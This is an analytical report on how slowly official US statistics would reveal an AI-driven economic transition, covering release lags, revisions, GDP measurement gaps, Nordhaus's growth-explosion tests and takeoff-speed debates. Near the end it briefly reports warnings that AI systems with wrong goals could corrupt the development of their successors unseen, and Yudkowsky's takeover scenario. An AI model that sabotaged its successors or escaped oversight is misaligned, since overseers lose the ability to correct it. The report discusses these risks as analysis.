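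In Esposito and Zhang's model, a sudden improvement in AI immediately cuts the hours that firms pay for by 4.6%. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, hours fall by only about a quarter of a percent and then recover. In a workforce of 160 million, the sudden drop is equivalent to losing about seven million jobs, and the gradual one about 400,000. The jobs figures would therefore clearly show a rapid transition, but only while it was happening.

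Job figures that show no disruption are also hard to interpret. Esposito and Zhang looked at job creation and losses up to the first quarter of 2026 and found no difference between industries with more and less exposure to AI. Their model predicts this result if AI has large effects but spreads slowly. They acknowledge that the result would be the same if AI had no effect on payrolls.

The opposing argument is that firms can cut entry-level hiring before they reorganise. A manager who expects AI to handle junior work next year can cancel this year's graduate intake before buying any software. Hiring could then fall before AI is widely used, and well before layoffs begin. But the fall would reflect managers' beliefs about AI, which could be wrong.

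Employers' explanations don't clearly show whether AI is causing job cuts. In a British Standards Institution survey that Jacobs describes, 39% of more than 850 executives said AI had already led them to cut entry-level roles. Cappelli's impression from employers is that AI is mainly an excuse for cuts they wanted to make anyway. *The Capability Transfer* also reports that American employers' median hiring plan for the class of 2026 went from a 2.4% cut in the autumn to a 5.6% increase in the spring.

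Even if AI caused the whole decline in junior hiring, the decline would be weak evidence of how close AI is to doing most human work. Answering customers' questions and writing simple programs were common entry-level tasks, and AI could take over both without being able to run a project or do original research.

Job losses among experienced workers would be harder to explain this way, since their work depends more on judgement and unwritten knowledge. But between late 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10%.

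## How far behind events are official economic statistics?

American agencies publish a first estimate of most economic changes within one to three months. Figures reliable enough to show a modest effect of AI take five months to almost two years, and AI systems improve a great deal in that time. Some of AI's effects on output never appear in the national accounts.

### The timetable

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the main American figures on jobs and productivity, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes gross domestic product (GDP). Most of the delay figures below come from their 2026 calendars, chiefly the BLS's *CES News Release Dates* and August calendar, and the BEA's *Release Schedule*.

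| Figure | First estimate | More reliable figure |
|---|---|---|
| Payrolls | 3 weeks after the survey week | 11 to 22 months |
| Job openings | 5 weeks after the month ends | With the yearly payroll correction |
| Full employer count | 5 months after the quarter ends | The same figure |
| GDP | 4 weeks after the quarter ends | 12 weeks, with further revisions later |
| Output per hour, all business | 5 weeks after the quarter ends | 9 to 10 weeks |
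| Output by industry, needed for sector productivity | 12 weeks after the quarter ends | Later revisions |
| Total factor productivity | Normally the following spring | Later revisions |

In the payroll survey, a sample of employers report how many people they paid in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. Once a year, BLS replaces its estimate for March with a nearly complete count, drawn mainly from employers' unemployment insurance filings, and publishes the corrected figures the following February. It therefore corrects a March figure after 11 months, but an April figure only after 22, because that correction depends on the next March's count.

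Economists who need figures quickly can use the full count itself. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages* covers more than 95% of American jobs, with detail by industry and county. The count for April to June 2026 was due on 2 December.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes output per hour for business as a whole fairly quickly. Comparing industries, such as finance and construction, takes longer because the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes output by industry only with its third estimate of GDP. Total factor productivity takes longer still because it also requires estimates of capital, and BLS normally publishes it once a year.

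### A sudden change, month by month

Suppose that companies across the United States began handing much of their office work to AI on 1 July 2026. The table shows when official statistics covering that change would be published. Dates after December 2026 assume that the agencies' delays stay the same. The last column shows how much METR's time horizon would have grown since 1 July if it doubled every four months, a factor of $2^{m/4}$ after $m$ months.

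| Date | New figure | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2026 | Payrolls for July | 1.2-fold |
| 1 September 2026 | Job openings for July | 1.4-fold |
| 29 October 2026 | First estimate of third-quarter GDP | 2-fold |
| 8 December 2026 | Revised output per hour | 2.5-fold |
| 23 December 2026 | Output by industry | 2.7-fold |
| About March 2027 | Full employer count for the third quarter | 4-fold |
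| Spring 2027 | Total factor productivity for 2026 | About 5-fold |
| About August 2027 | Preliminary payroll correction | 11-fold |
| February 2028 | Final payroll correction | 27-fold |

During a one-year delay, the time horizon of the best AI systems doubles three times, an eightfold increase. If they could do four-hour tasks when the change began, they could do 32-hour tasks by the time statistics showed it a year later. The economic effect may not have grown eightfold, since longer time horizons don't increase output at a fixed rate.

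Outsiders would have to wait longer for evidence of a small change than of a large one. A sudden loss equivalent to seven million jobs, as in Esposito and Zhang's model, would far exceed the payroll survey's margin of error, so the report on 7 August would have been enough to show it. A loss of 20,000 jobs a month would have fallen within that margin, and the full count in about March 2027 would probably have been the first solid evidence.

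BLS reported a surprise drop in employment for July 2026, according to Reuters (2026). BEA now estimates that GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the same quarter. Rapid automation could produce fewer jobs and faster growth, but so could one bad month in a noisy survey during an investment boom, and the early totals aren't enough to distinguish between the two.

### Corrections and missing data

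The largest recent error was in the payroll count for March 2025. That September, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025) estimated that the survey had overcounted employment by 911,000. The Bureau's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) put the final correction at 862,000 jobs, or 0.5% of the total. Corrections over the previous ten years had averaged 0.2%.

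For comparison, young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen since late 2022 by the equivalent of less than 0.6% of all jobs in ADP's payroll records. One year's error in the official survey was therefore about as large as three and a half years of the best-known job losses that economists have linked to AI.

The latest correction looks much smaller. In August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National) Summary* (2026) put the overcount for March 2026 at 79,000 jobs. The final figure is due in February 2027. But the overcount among private employers was 178,000, and an undercount of government jobs offset more than half of it.

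Errors also tend to be larger in the industries where AI should have an effect first. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *BLS Establishment Survey National Estimates Revised to Incorporate March 2024 Benchmarks* (2025) lowered the estimate of total employment by 0.4%, but lowered the estimates for information by 2.1% and for professional and business services by 1.7%. From 2014 to 2024, the yearly correction for information averaged about 1.8%, up or down, so AI could remove 1% of the industry's jobs while the monthly figures showed a gain.

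The correction can also blur the timing of job losses. BLS assumes that its error built up steadily over the year, so it spreads the correction evenly across the months. If the survey missed a loss of 600,000 jobs in July 2026, the corrected series would show about 50,000 of those losses in each month from April 2026 to March 2027. The sudden loss would look like a slow decline, and economists would need the full count to date it.

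When fewer employers answer the payroll survey, the estimate relies on a smaller and perhaps less typical group. BLS also uses a model to forecast the jobs gained and lost as firms open and close. An AI transition might change how many firms open or close, and a model built on past patterns would be slow to reflect the change.

Sometimes official figures are missing altogether. During the US government shutdown of autumn 2025, nobody collected the October household survey, which provides the unemployment rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics said it would not collect the data afterwards, according to TradingView's *Schedule for US economic data delayed by government shutdown*. Data on unemployment among young graduates will therefore always lack that month.

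Other figures came late. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2025) cancelled its first estimate of third-quarter GDP and scheduled an initial figure for 23 December, 12 weeks after the quarter ended instead of the usual four. The Bureau of Labor Statistics scheduled second-quarter data from its full employer count for 19 December, without the usual news release (*Revised County Employment and Wages release dates*, 2025). A similar shutdown during a crunch period would leave the public without several of the main economic figures for months.

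Revisions to GDP can be large even in normal times. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put annualized growth at 1.5%. Two months later, the bureau's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) put it at 2.2%. For the third quarter, the bureau's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the estimate from 3.4% to 4.3%.

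That last revision depended partly on how statisticians measure prices. BEA measures the quantity of software that companies bought by dividing their spending by a price index, so the same spending counts as more software when the index is revised down. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) reports that software led the upward revision to investment, mainly because BLS had revised its software prices.

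Revisions of this size would easily hide the productivity effect Acemoglu estimates for AI, about 0.7 percentage points spread over ten years, but not growth of 30% a year.

### What GDP misses

Even an accurate GDP figure doesn't show how much of GDP comes from AI. The 2025 edition of the international standard for national accounts classifies AI as a distinct type of software (Coyle and Poquiz, *Making AI Count*, 2025). But Soto and colleagues found no separate line for AI in the American accounts in July 2026, so economists have to infer AI investment from broader categories.

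Imported hardware makes this harder. Suppose a company building a data centre spends $7 billion on imported servers and $3 billion on American builders and equipment. Investment rises by $10 billion, but GDP measures domestic production, so BEA subtracts the $7 billion of imports and GDP rises by only $3 billion.

In the third quarter of 2026, spending on business equipment grew at an annual rate of 21.8%, while total imports subtracted 2.58 percentage points from GDP growth, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026). Imports are subtracted because investment and consumption already include foreign goods, so the subtraction doesn't mean that imported chips made the economy smaller. If companies stopped buying imported servers in a crash, investment and imports would fall together, and GDP would change much less than chip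 sales.

Soto and colleagues estimate the contribution of AI investment by adding up software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, and then adjusting for trade in computers. For each category, the main part of the calculation is

$$\text{contribution to growth}\approx\frac{\text{spending on the category}}{\text{GDP}}\times 4\times\text{growth in the quarter}$$

If a category were 1% of GDP and grew by 5% in a quarter, it would contribute $0.01\times4\times5=0.2$ percentage points to annualized GDP growth. The 4 turns quarterly growth into an annual rate.

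Some imported computers go to households and are not part of AI investment. Soto and colleagues therefore count only a fraction of computer imports, equal to the share of capital goods in all imports of capital and consumer goods. When companies buy unusually many servers, the true fraction is probably higher. If so, the method subtracts too little and overstates what the boom adds to GDP.

By one estimate, these categories of investment contributed meaningfully to GDP growth from 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, with software and computer equipment contributing most. The net contribution varied a lot between quarters because imports sometimes offset much of the investment. The total also includes ordinary software and power lines that have nothing to do with AI. The estimate is fair evidence that building for AI has raised GDP, but it doesn't measure what companies produce with AI.

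Much of that production may add little to GDP because it is free or cheap. Most ChatGPT users don't pay for it, and Coyle and Poquiz explain that national accounts don't record the value these users get as household consumption.

Statisticians may also mistake a fall in the price of a service for a fall in output. If an AI service drafts a contract for $50 as well as a lawyer did for $1,000, spending on that contract falls by 95%. Statisticians will record unchanged output if they recognise that the same contract has become 95% cheaper. But if they treat the AI service as a different and inferior product, they will record a collapse in legal output, although clients have lost nothing. Statisticians can adjust for quality when cars or computers improve because they can list the features, but the features of legal advice are much harder to list.

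Many public services have no price, so statisticians often value their output at the cost of providing it. If AI let a benefits office do the same work with half its staff, its output in the national accounts could fall by almost half. Coyle and Poquiz warn that measured GDP could therefore fall, at least in the short run, even as services get faster and better.

They compare AI with the steam engine. Had national accounts existed during the Industrial Revolution, they would have shown more steam engines and more cotton, but not the shift from home workshops to factories. To see that shift, observers would have needed to count factories and urban textile workers. Today's occupational categories have the same weakness. If a newspaper uses AI to draft routine articles and keeps a few people to check them, the statistics show fewer journalists, but not that those who remain do a different job.

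### The productivity J-curve

Firms usually have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology. They redesign jobs, retrain staff and clean up their data, which costs money now and raises output later. Buying a new machine does the same, but the accounts record the machine as investment and mostly don't record reorganisation that way.

The economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson showed in 2021 how this distorts measured productivity. In an invented example, a firm has 100 employees who each normally produce one unit of output a year. For two years, it assigns ten of them to reorganising its work around AI. The last column counts their work as investment, valued at what they would otherwise have produced.

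| Year | Employees serving customers | Employees reorganising | Recorded output per person | Output per person with reorganisation counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

In year 2, recorded productivity falls by 10%, although the staff are as productive as before. In year 4, the firm benefits from the reorganisation, and recorded productivity jumps by 28%, although the true increase is 15%. On a graph, the dip followed by the steep rise looks like the letter J. Measured total factor productivity is distorted in the same way, because the firm's new way of working is a form of capital that nobody has counted.

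The theory explains how AI could be very useful while productivity figures look ordinary. But a firm that spent two years on a useless reorganisation would have the same figures in years 2 and 3, so flat productivity can't show whether a boom is coming. The dip might also be short in a fast transition, since capable AI systems could do much of the reorganising themselves.

### Why faster tasks don't add up

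Experiments often find that AI makes people much faster at particular tasks. Soto and colleagues looked for similar gains across whole sectors by calculating growth in output per hour:

$$\text{productivity growth}=\Delta\ln(\text{real output})-\Delta\ln(\text{hours worked})$$

They sorted industries by exposure to AI. The most exposed were information, finance, and professional and business services, while the least exposed included construction, utilities, hospitality and transport. Productivity appears to have grown faster in the more exposed industries, but the trends in all three exposure groups have been fairly steady. If AI had already had a large effect, the gap should have widened after companies adopted it. The comparison is reasonable evidence against a large effect on recorded productivity so far, but much weaker evidence against a large effect on actual productivity, because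 output is hardest to measure in the most exposed industries.

Bottlenecks are one reason why faster tasks may not raise output much. If a task takes up a share $s$ of the work and AI makes it $k$ times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}$$

If a programmer spends 30% of the day writing code and AI doubles the speed of that part, the whole job goes only about 1.18 times as fast. Even infinitely fast coding would make the job only 1.43 times as fast, because the other 70% of the work would still take as long.

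Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a gap of this kind in software. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. If activity measures the speed of coding, the formula gives both numbers when coding is about 36% of the work behind a release, which would leave almost two thirds for testing, review, planning and other work that AI had not sped up. This estimate is only suggestive, because AI might also encourage people to write code that nobody needs.

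Gains at one firm also may not show up in the national figures. A company may produce more software without finding more customers for it, and staff who save an hour may not spend it on other work. When other industries use AI as an input, its contribution appears in their output instead of the AI industry's.

The same formula shows why small gains today are poor evidence about a transition. If AI does half of a job 100 times as fast, the whole job goes about twice as fast. If it does 90% of the job at that speed, the whole job goes about 9 times as fast, and at 100% it goes 100 times as fast. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. National productivity could therefore stay almost normal until AI was close to doing everything, then rise very quickly while the official figures for total factor productivity still covered only the previous year.

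### Faster sources

Weekly claims for unemployment benefits are the quickest official check on layoffs. State offices count applications, so the figures don't depend on which employers answer a survey. Khaleej Times reported that first-time claims were at a 57-year low in late November 2026, which is strong evidence that AI was not causing mass layoffs at the time. But people who have never had a job usually can't claim, so these figures would miss a fall in hiring of new graduates.

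Payroll companies' records can show that fall, but in ADP's data the gap between young workers in more and less exposed occupations is six times as large as in the government's yearly survey. The records are therefore better for spotting changes within the firms they cover than for estimating the national total, and researchers still need the slow official count to correct them.

Job advertisements could change even earlier, since employers advertise before they hire. Coyle and Poquiz caution that online advertisements don't represent all jobs and don't always describe the work accurately. Some list several programming languages when the job mainly involves spreadsheets. Employers could also add "AI skills" to an advertisement without changing the job, which would make AI appear to be spreading faster than it is.

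Forecasting models can estimate GDP before BEA does. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's *Latest Third-Quarter GDP Growth Estimate 4.6 Percent Wed, 26 Aug 2026* (2026) put growth at 4.6% with five weeks of the quarter left. That was closer to BEA's later estimate of 4.3% than BEA's first estimate, 3.4%, was. One accurate forecast could easily be luck. The model also aims to predict official GDP, so it leaves out the same free services and uncounted investment.

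AI developers' usage records, such as the Anthropic Economic Index, come closest to showing what people do with AI as it happens. But a surge in requests to Claude could mean that people are getting more done or that they are repeating failed attempts, and developers decide which records to publish. Coyle and Poquiz suggest that statistical agencies agree terms for using technology companies' data and also survey workers about how long their tasks take. Such a survey could detect time savings well before they raised measured output.

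## Do tests for an approaching growth explosion show anything yet?

As of mid-2026, tests for an approaching growth explosion show no clear sign of one. The strongest positive results are that capital owners receive a growing share of American income and that software and research make up a growing share of business assets. Both trends began long before generative AI, so they are weak evidence that AI is about to transform the economy.

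In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) proposed the best-known tests of whether progress in computing could make economic growth speed up without limit. He called this a singularity and, for practical purposes, dated it from when growth passes 20% a year. The 2017 draft uses American data up to about 2015, and the final version appeared in 2021.

### How growth could explode

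The cost of a standard computation fell by about 53% a year from 1940 to 2014, yet growth didn't explode. Nordhaus's explanation is that production also needs people, energy and materials. His model groups these under "labour", which grows slowly or not at all. Computers and software are "information capital", which keeps improving. Output then grows at the rate

$$g_Y=\varepsilon\,(g_A+g_K)+(1-\varepsilon)\,g_L$$

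where $g_A$ is how fast capital improves, $g_K$ is how fast its quantity grows, and $g_L$ is how fast labour grows. The term $\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. In competitive markets, it equals capital's share of income.

If $\varepsilon$ is constant, growth settles at a steady rate. If it rises towards 1, labour stops limiting output. Computers then produce the income that pays for more and better computers, and growth keeps accelerating.

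Whether $\varepsilon$ climbs depends on how easily capital can replace labour. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. In a standard version of the model,

$$\frac{\text{capital's share of income}}{\text{labour's share of income}}=\text{constant}\times\left(\frac{\text{wage}}{\text{cost of capital}}\right)^{\sigma-1}$$

Here the cost of capital means the cost of enough capital to do a fixed amount of work. Suppose it halves relative to wages. With $\sigma=1.25$, firms buy enough extra capital that their spending on it rises by 19% relative to their spending on labour. With $\sigma=0.8$, they buy more capital but spend 13% less on it relative to labour. In the second case, labour's share of income grows, and better computers eventually make no difference to growth.

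Nordhaus simulated an economy with $\sigma=1.25$, a fixed workforce and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth took off after about 70 years. Nearly all income eventually went to capital, but wages also rose, and were growing by 200% a year in year 80, because the economy grew faster than labor's share of it shrank.

He also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods that technology makes cheaper. Across 89 categories of American spending since 1929, they had shifted slightly away from those goods, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. A shift towards them could have raised growth only to the rate of the fastest-improving industries, so it couldn't have caused an explosion by itself.

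### The six tests

| Test | Reason for it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above 1 | Growth explodes only if capital replaces labour easily | Ambiguous: most estimates are close to 1 |
| Rising productivity growth | An explosion means ever more output from the same labour | Negative: growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 |
| Rising capital share of income | Labour stops limiting growth as this share nears 100% | Positive: up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 |
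| Accelerating rise in capital relative to output | Information capital should pile up faster than output grows | Negative: the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | This share should also approach 100% | Positive, although the share of computers and similar equipment had recently fallen |
| Fast productivity growth outside information technology | If statistics miss improvements in computers, industries that use them should show unexplained gains | Negative: no broad acceleration up to 2014 |

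Nordhaus extended the two positive trends into the future. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income passes 80%. At the recent pace, that would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to dominate the capital stock. He concluded that "the Singularity is not near".

These dates depend on the assumption that capital will replace labour no more easily than it did before 2015. AI that can do whole jobs would make that assumption false. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) notes that economists dispute the elasticity of substitution between the two, and that it may not be stable.

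Growth might even explode in an economy that fails the first test. In the model from *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), different tasks complement one another, so capital and labour start out as poor substitutes. But machines keep improving as they gather data, and eventually they can replace people task by task. A low elasticity of substitution today would therefore be weak evidence against a later explosion.

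### Stanford's tracker

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Transformation Tracker* (2026) keeps three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. It drops the elasticity of substitution because timely estimates are hard to maintain and interpret. It also drops productivity growth that official accounts miss, since nobody regularly publishes a suitable estimate. The lab now surveys how much people would have to be paid to give up generative AI, but this is not one of the tracker's 12 indicators.

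The lab drops the test of capital relative to output because it doubts that the ratio would rise. Companies might raise the ratio at first by building a lot of capital before it produces much, but the ratio would fall later as each machine produced more and more.

Part of this disagreement comes from how one counts capital. If a new computer is twice as good as an old one, Nordhaus counts it as twice as much capital. If one counts it as a single computer instead, his own equations imply that output per computer eventually rises and the ratio falls, as the lab expects.

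The lab adds growth in output, output per hour, energy use and electricity generation. It also adds real interest rates, which it expects to rise before a growth explosion because people who expect to be richer save less. Nordhaus predicts that real rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated, so he would presumably count a rise as evidence against an approaching explosion.

The most unusual additions trace how much of a product's price goes to workers and how much goes to owners of capital, counting the manufacturer, its suppliers and their suppliers. If the capital owners' total share for electronics reached 100%, machines would be making more machines without any human labour.

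This table gives the tracker's readings on 1 July 2026.

| Indicator | Evidence of transformation | What the data show |
|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | Strong | Long upward trend continues |
| Software and research as a share of business assets | Strong | Long upward trend continues |
| Real interest rates | Mild | High, but not decisively unusual |
| Computing and similar equipment as a share of all business equipment | Mild | Back to its level in the early 2000s |
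| Software as a share of software and research assets | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above average |
| Output growth | Neutral | Near average |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Growth in output per hour | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's total share for electronics | Neutral | Flat or falling slightly |
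| Highest total capital share in any industry | Neutral | Flat, below its earlier peak |
| Growth in energy use | Neutral | Near average |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation", and a later edition of its overview page repeats that conclusion. Mild signals deserve caution, because the computing equipment share was just as high after the dot-com boom and no growth explosion followed.

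The neutral productivity readings contrast with the views of the lab's director, Erik Brynjolfsson. In February 2026, he estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade. He argued that firms were moving from the investment phase of the productivity J-curve to a "harvest phase". The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* objects that spending on AI infrastructure could explain much of the growth he cites, and notes that he co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI.

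Later figures give his argument only modest support. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) reports slower growth in the year to the third quarter of 2026 than he estimated for 2025. According to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. That improvement began three years before ChatGPT. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), also concludes that the recent pickup probably has causes older than generative AI.

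### What a strong reading means

For each indicator, the lab fits a straight-line trend to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019 and estimates how far the indicator tends to stray from that trend and for how long. It then simulates many histories with the same behaviour, refits the trend to each one to allow for errors in the estimate, and projects values for the years after 2019.

Finally, the lab averages the latest year of actual data and compares the result with these projections. A value at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of transformation, and a value from the 80th up to the 95th counts as mild evidence. A value at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory evidence, and anything else is neutral.

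The projections stay centred on the old trend's 2010 level instead of continuing the trend, so an indicator that keeps rising at its old pace will eventually receive a strong reading. Suppose a share was 30% in 1997 and rises by 0.3 points every year. It reaches 33.9% in 2010 and 38.7% in 2026. If it normally differs from its trend by about one point, the 95th percentile of the projection is roughly 35.5%. The 2026 share is well above that level, even though its pace of growth hasn't changed since 1997.

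The lab chose this deliberately because it wants persistent trends to count as evidence. In Nordhaus's model, capital's share rises for decades before growth takes off, which gives some reason to count them. But the trend would also continue if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology, so by the likelihood test, a strong reading of this kind should barely change anyone's estimate of how near a transition is.

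Testing 12 indicators also creates many chances for a false alarm. If each had a 5% chance of a strong reading by luck, and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be

$$1-0.95^{12}\approx 0.46.$$

The chance of two or more would be about 12%. Six readings of mild or above are harder to explain by luck, which would typically produce only two or three. The chance of six or more is about 2%.

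That 2% is too low, because the indicators are not independent. Software appears in two of the asset shares, and output per hour tends to move with total output. These overlaps lower the chance of at least one false alarm below 46%, but raise the chance of several at once. The upward trends also make a false alarm more likely.

The cut-offs can also make small movements look important. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) counted two strong, three mild and seven neutral readings in May. In July it had one more mild reading, for real interest rates. An earlier version of the page, called *Takeoff Tracker*, had rated them neutral, but the lab's comment on them was the same in both versions.

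### Is labour's share the best marker?

Capital's share of income rises when labour's share falls. In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), the economist Joel Prakken calls a falling labour share the "surefire marker" that firms are adopting AI agents. He argues that AI agents can almost perfectly replace workers in some occupations and are quickly getting cheaper, so he expects firms to switch to them heavily enough to raise capital's share.

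Theory supports him if AI replaces most labour. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review a range of growth models and find that full automation of production would greatly raise growth and lower labour's share, but that wages could rise or fall. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) presents a model in which more AI lowers labour's share whenever the elasticity of substitution is above 1, but lowers wages only when it is above about 3. Workers could therefore get steadily richer while their share of income shrank.

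The Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share of business output at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. But the share has been falling for decades, and Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) mentions weaker unions and the move of factory jobs abroad. Nordhaus warned that much of the rise in capital's share might come from housing or measurement errors. Higher profit margins at firms with little competition could also explain some of the rise.

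Tariffs distort the recent figures for labour's share of output. Suppose workers receive $55 of every $100 of output, and the government takes $8 in taxes on production and imports. Labour's share is 55%. If new customs duties add $2 to both taxes and the value of output, the share falls to 54%, although neither workers nor owners have gained or lost anything. Leaving out the taxes gives $55 of $92, or 60%, in both cases. After this correction, Prakken found that labour's share fell from about 69% in 2000 to 61% in 2022, but did not decline further between ChatGPT's release and early 2026.

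Revisions can be as large as the changes people want to explain. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reported a labour share of 54.1% for the first quarter of 2026, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics later lowered to 53.7%. The Bureau reported 52.8% for the second quarter, but it must have raised that figure later, because the third quarter's 53.0% was a record low.

A very fast transition would still stand out. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, describes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Growth reaches 15% a year, and labour's share falls from 60% to 45%. The share falls by nearly four points a year, about ten times the average pace that Prakken found between 2000 and 2022. The speed of a fall in labour's share is therefore much better evidence of such a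 transition than a record low.

### Can such tests give a warning?

Nordhaus wrote that an economy in which workers received almost no share of income was far off and would "flash warning signals", leaving people time to prepare. Brynjolfsson is less confident that conventional statistics would give warning in time. He says it is too risky for society to rely on lagging indicators of AI's effects, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) warns in its launch statement that people may recognise real changes "well after they occur". Yet the lab's own tracker mostly uses conventional statistics.

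Growth in output and productivity can't give much warning of a growth explosion, since it rises only once the explosion has begun. Capital's share of income could rise earlier, but how much earlier depends on how easily AI replaces people. If the cost of capital halved every four years relative to wages, then by the formula for income shares, capital's share would take 32 years to rise from 50% to 80% with an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of 1.25, the value in Nordhaus's simulation. It would take eight years with an elasticity of 2, and two years with an elasticity of 5.

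Nordhaus finds a long warning period largely because he assumes that machines replace people only slightly more easily than they did in the past. If AI agents are close to perfect substitutes for workers, as Prakken believes they are in some occupations, growth could rise almost as soon as capital's share of income does. Much of the remaining warning time could then pass before productivity data are published.

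## Could AI research speed up sharply before the economy changes?

AI research could speed up a great deal before output, employment or productivity changed. Economists disagree about whether the faster progress would sustain itself. If AI systems need more chips to keep improving, chip sales would still give some warning. If they need experience with real customers, revenue and employment figures would give some warning. If they need neither, most public figures could look ordinary until very late in the transition.

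### The dispute over GDP

Forecasters use "takeoff" to mean AI's shift from having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, lists the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definitions, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a fast one lasts minutes to days. It adds that people rarely specify what would count as a takeoff.

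In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Growth would therefore average about 19% a year for four years before it reached 100% in any one year. He expected a slow takeoff because he thought very powerful AI would arrive some years before incredibly powerful AI, and would already make the economy grow much faster.

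Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-third chance. His opponent, Eliezer Yudkowsky, thought economic growth could stay near 5% until AI abruptly killed everyone.

Even a takeoff that is slow by Christiano's definition might come with little warning. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes that AI can replace people perfectly and that its output triples every year. The table shows this case, with human output fixed at 100.

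| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
| 2 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 4 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 6 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles between years 1 and 5, and any ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling, so this counts as a slow takeoff. But growth looks normal in year 2, and by year 5 AI produces as much as everyone on Earth. If AI output quadrupled each year instead, the first one-year doubling of total output would begin when AI produced only half as much as people. Total output would have risen by little more than half over the previous four years, so the takeoff would count as fast.

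In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, later lead author of *AI 2027*, objected to using GDP at all. He argued that what matters is the point of no return, after which people can do little to change how AI turns out. That point could come well before or well after growth accelerates, and he thought before was more likely.

Commenters on his post compare this with the year 1700, roughly when an observer of world output might first have noticed something unusual. One argues that the point of no return had already passed by then. A reply gives a modern equivalent in which American output doubles in 15 years, then again in seven, and the observer suspects a new era of growth only at the end of those 22 years.

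For AI, the decisive event could happen inside a single company. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that AI systems with the wrong goals could corrupt the development of their successors. No statistical agency would record that, so GDP could be a poor warning sign of a crunch even if Christiano is right about growth.

### How better software could speed up its own improvement

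Chan and colleagues, who include senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, are most concerned about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI using better methods on the same chips. Companies can use better software almost immediately, whereas better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction.

Suppose that AI does all the research. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But good ideas also get harder to find. A quantity called the returns to research effort, $r$, measures which effect is stronger:

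$$\text{software efficiency}\propto(\text{total research done so far})^{r}$$

Each doubling of efficiency then takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the one before. Twice as many AI researchers are available to do it, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}=2^{1/r-1}.$$

If $r$ is 1, every doubling takes the same time. The table shows what happens when $r$ is above or below 1, using an invented figure of six months for the first doubling.

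| | $r=0.7$ | $r=1.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Change in time from one doubling to the next | 35% longer | 15% shorter |
| Fifth doubling | 20 months | 3.2 months |
| Tenth doubling | 87 months | 1.4 months |
| Total time for ten doublings | 27 years | 2.7 years |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. The two cases differ by only three months over the first two doublings, so an outsider would struggle to tell them apart early on.

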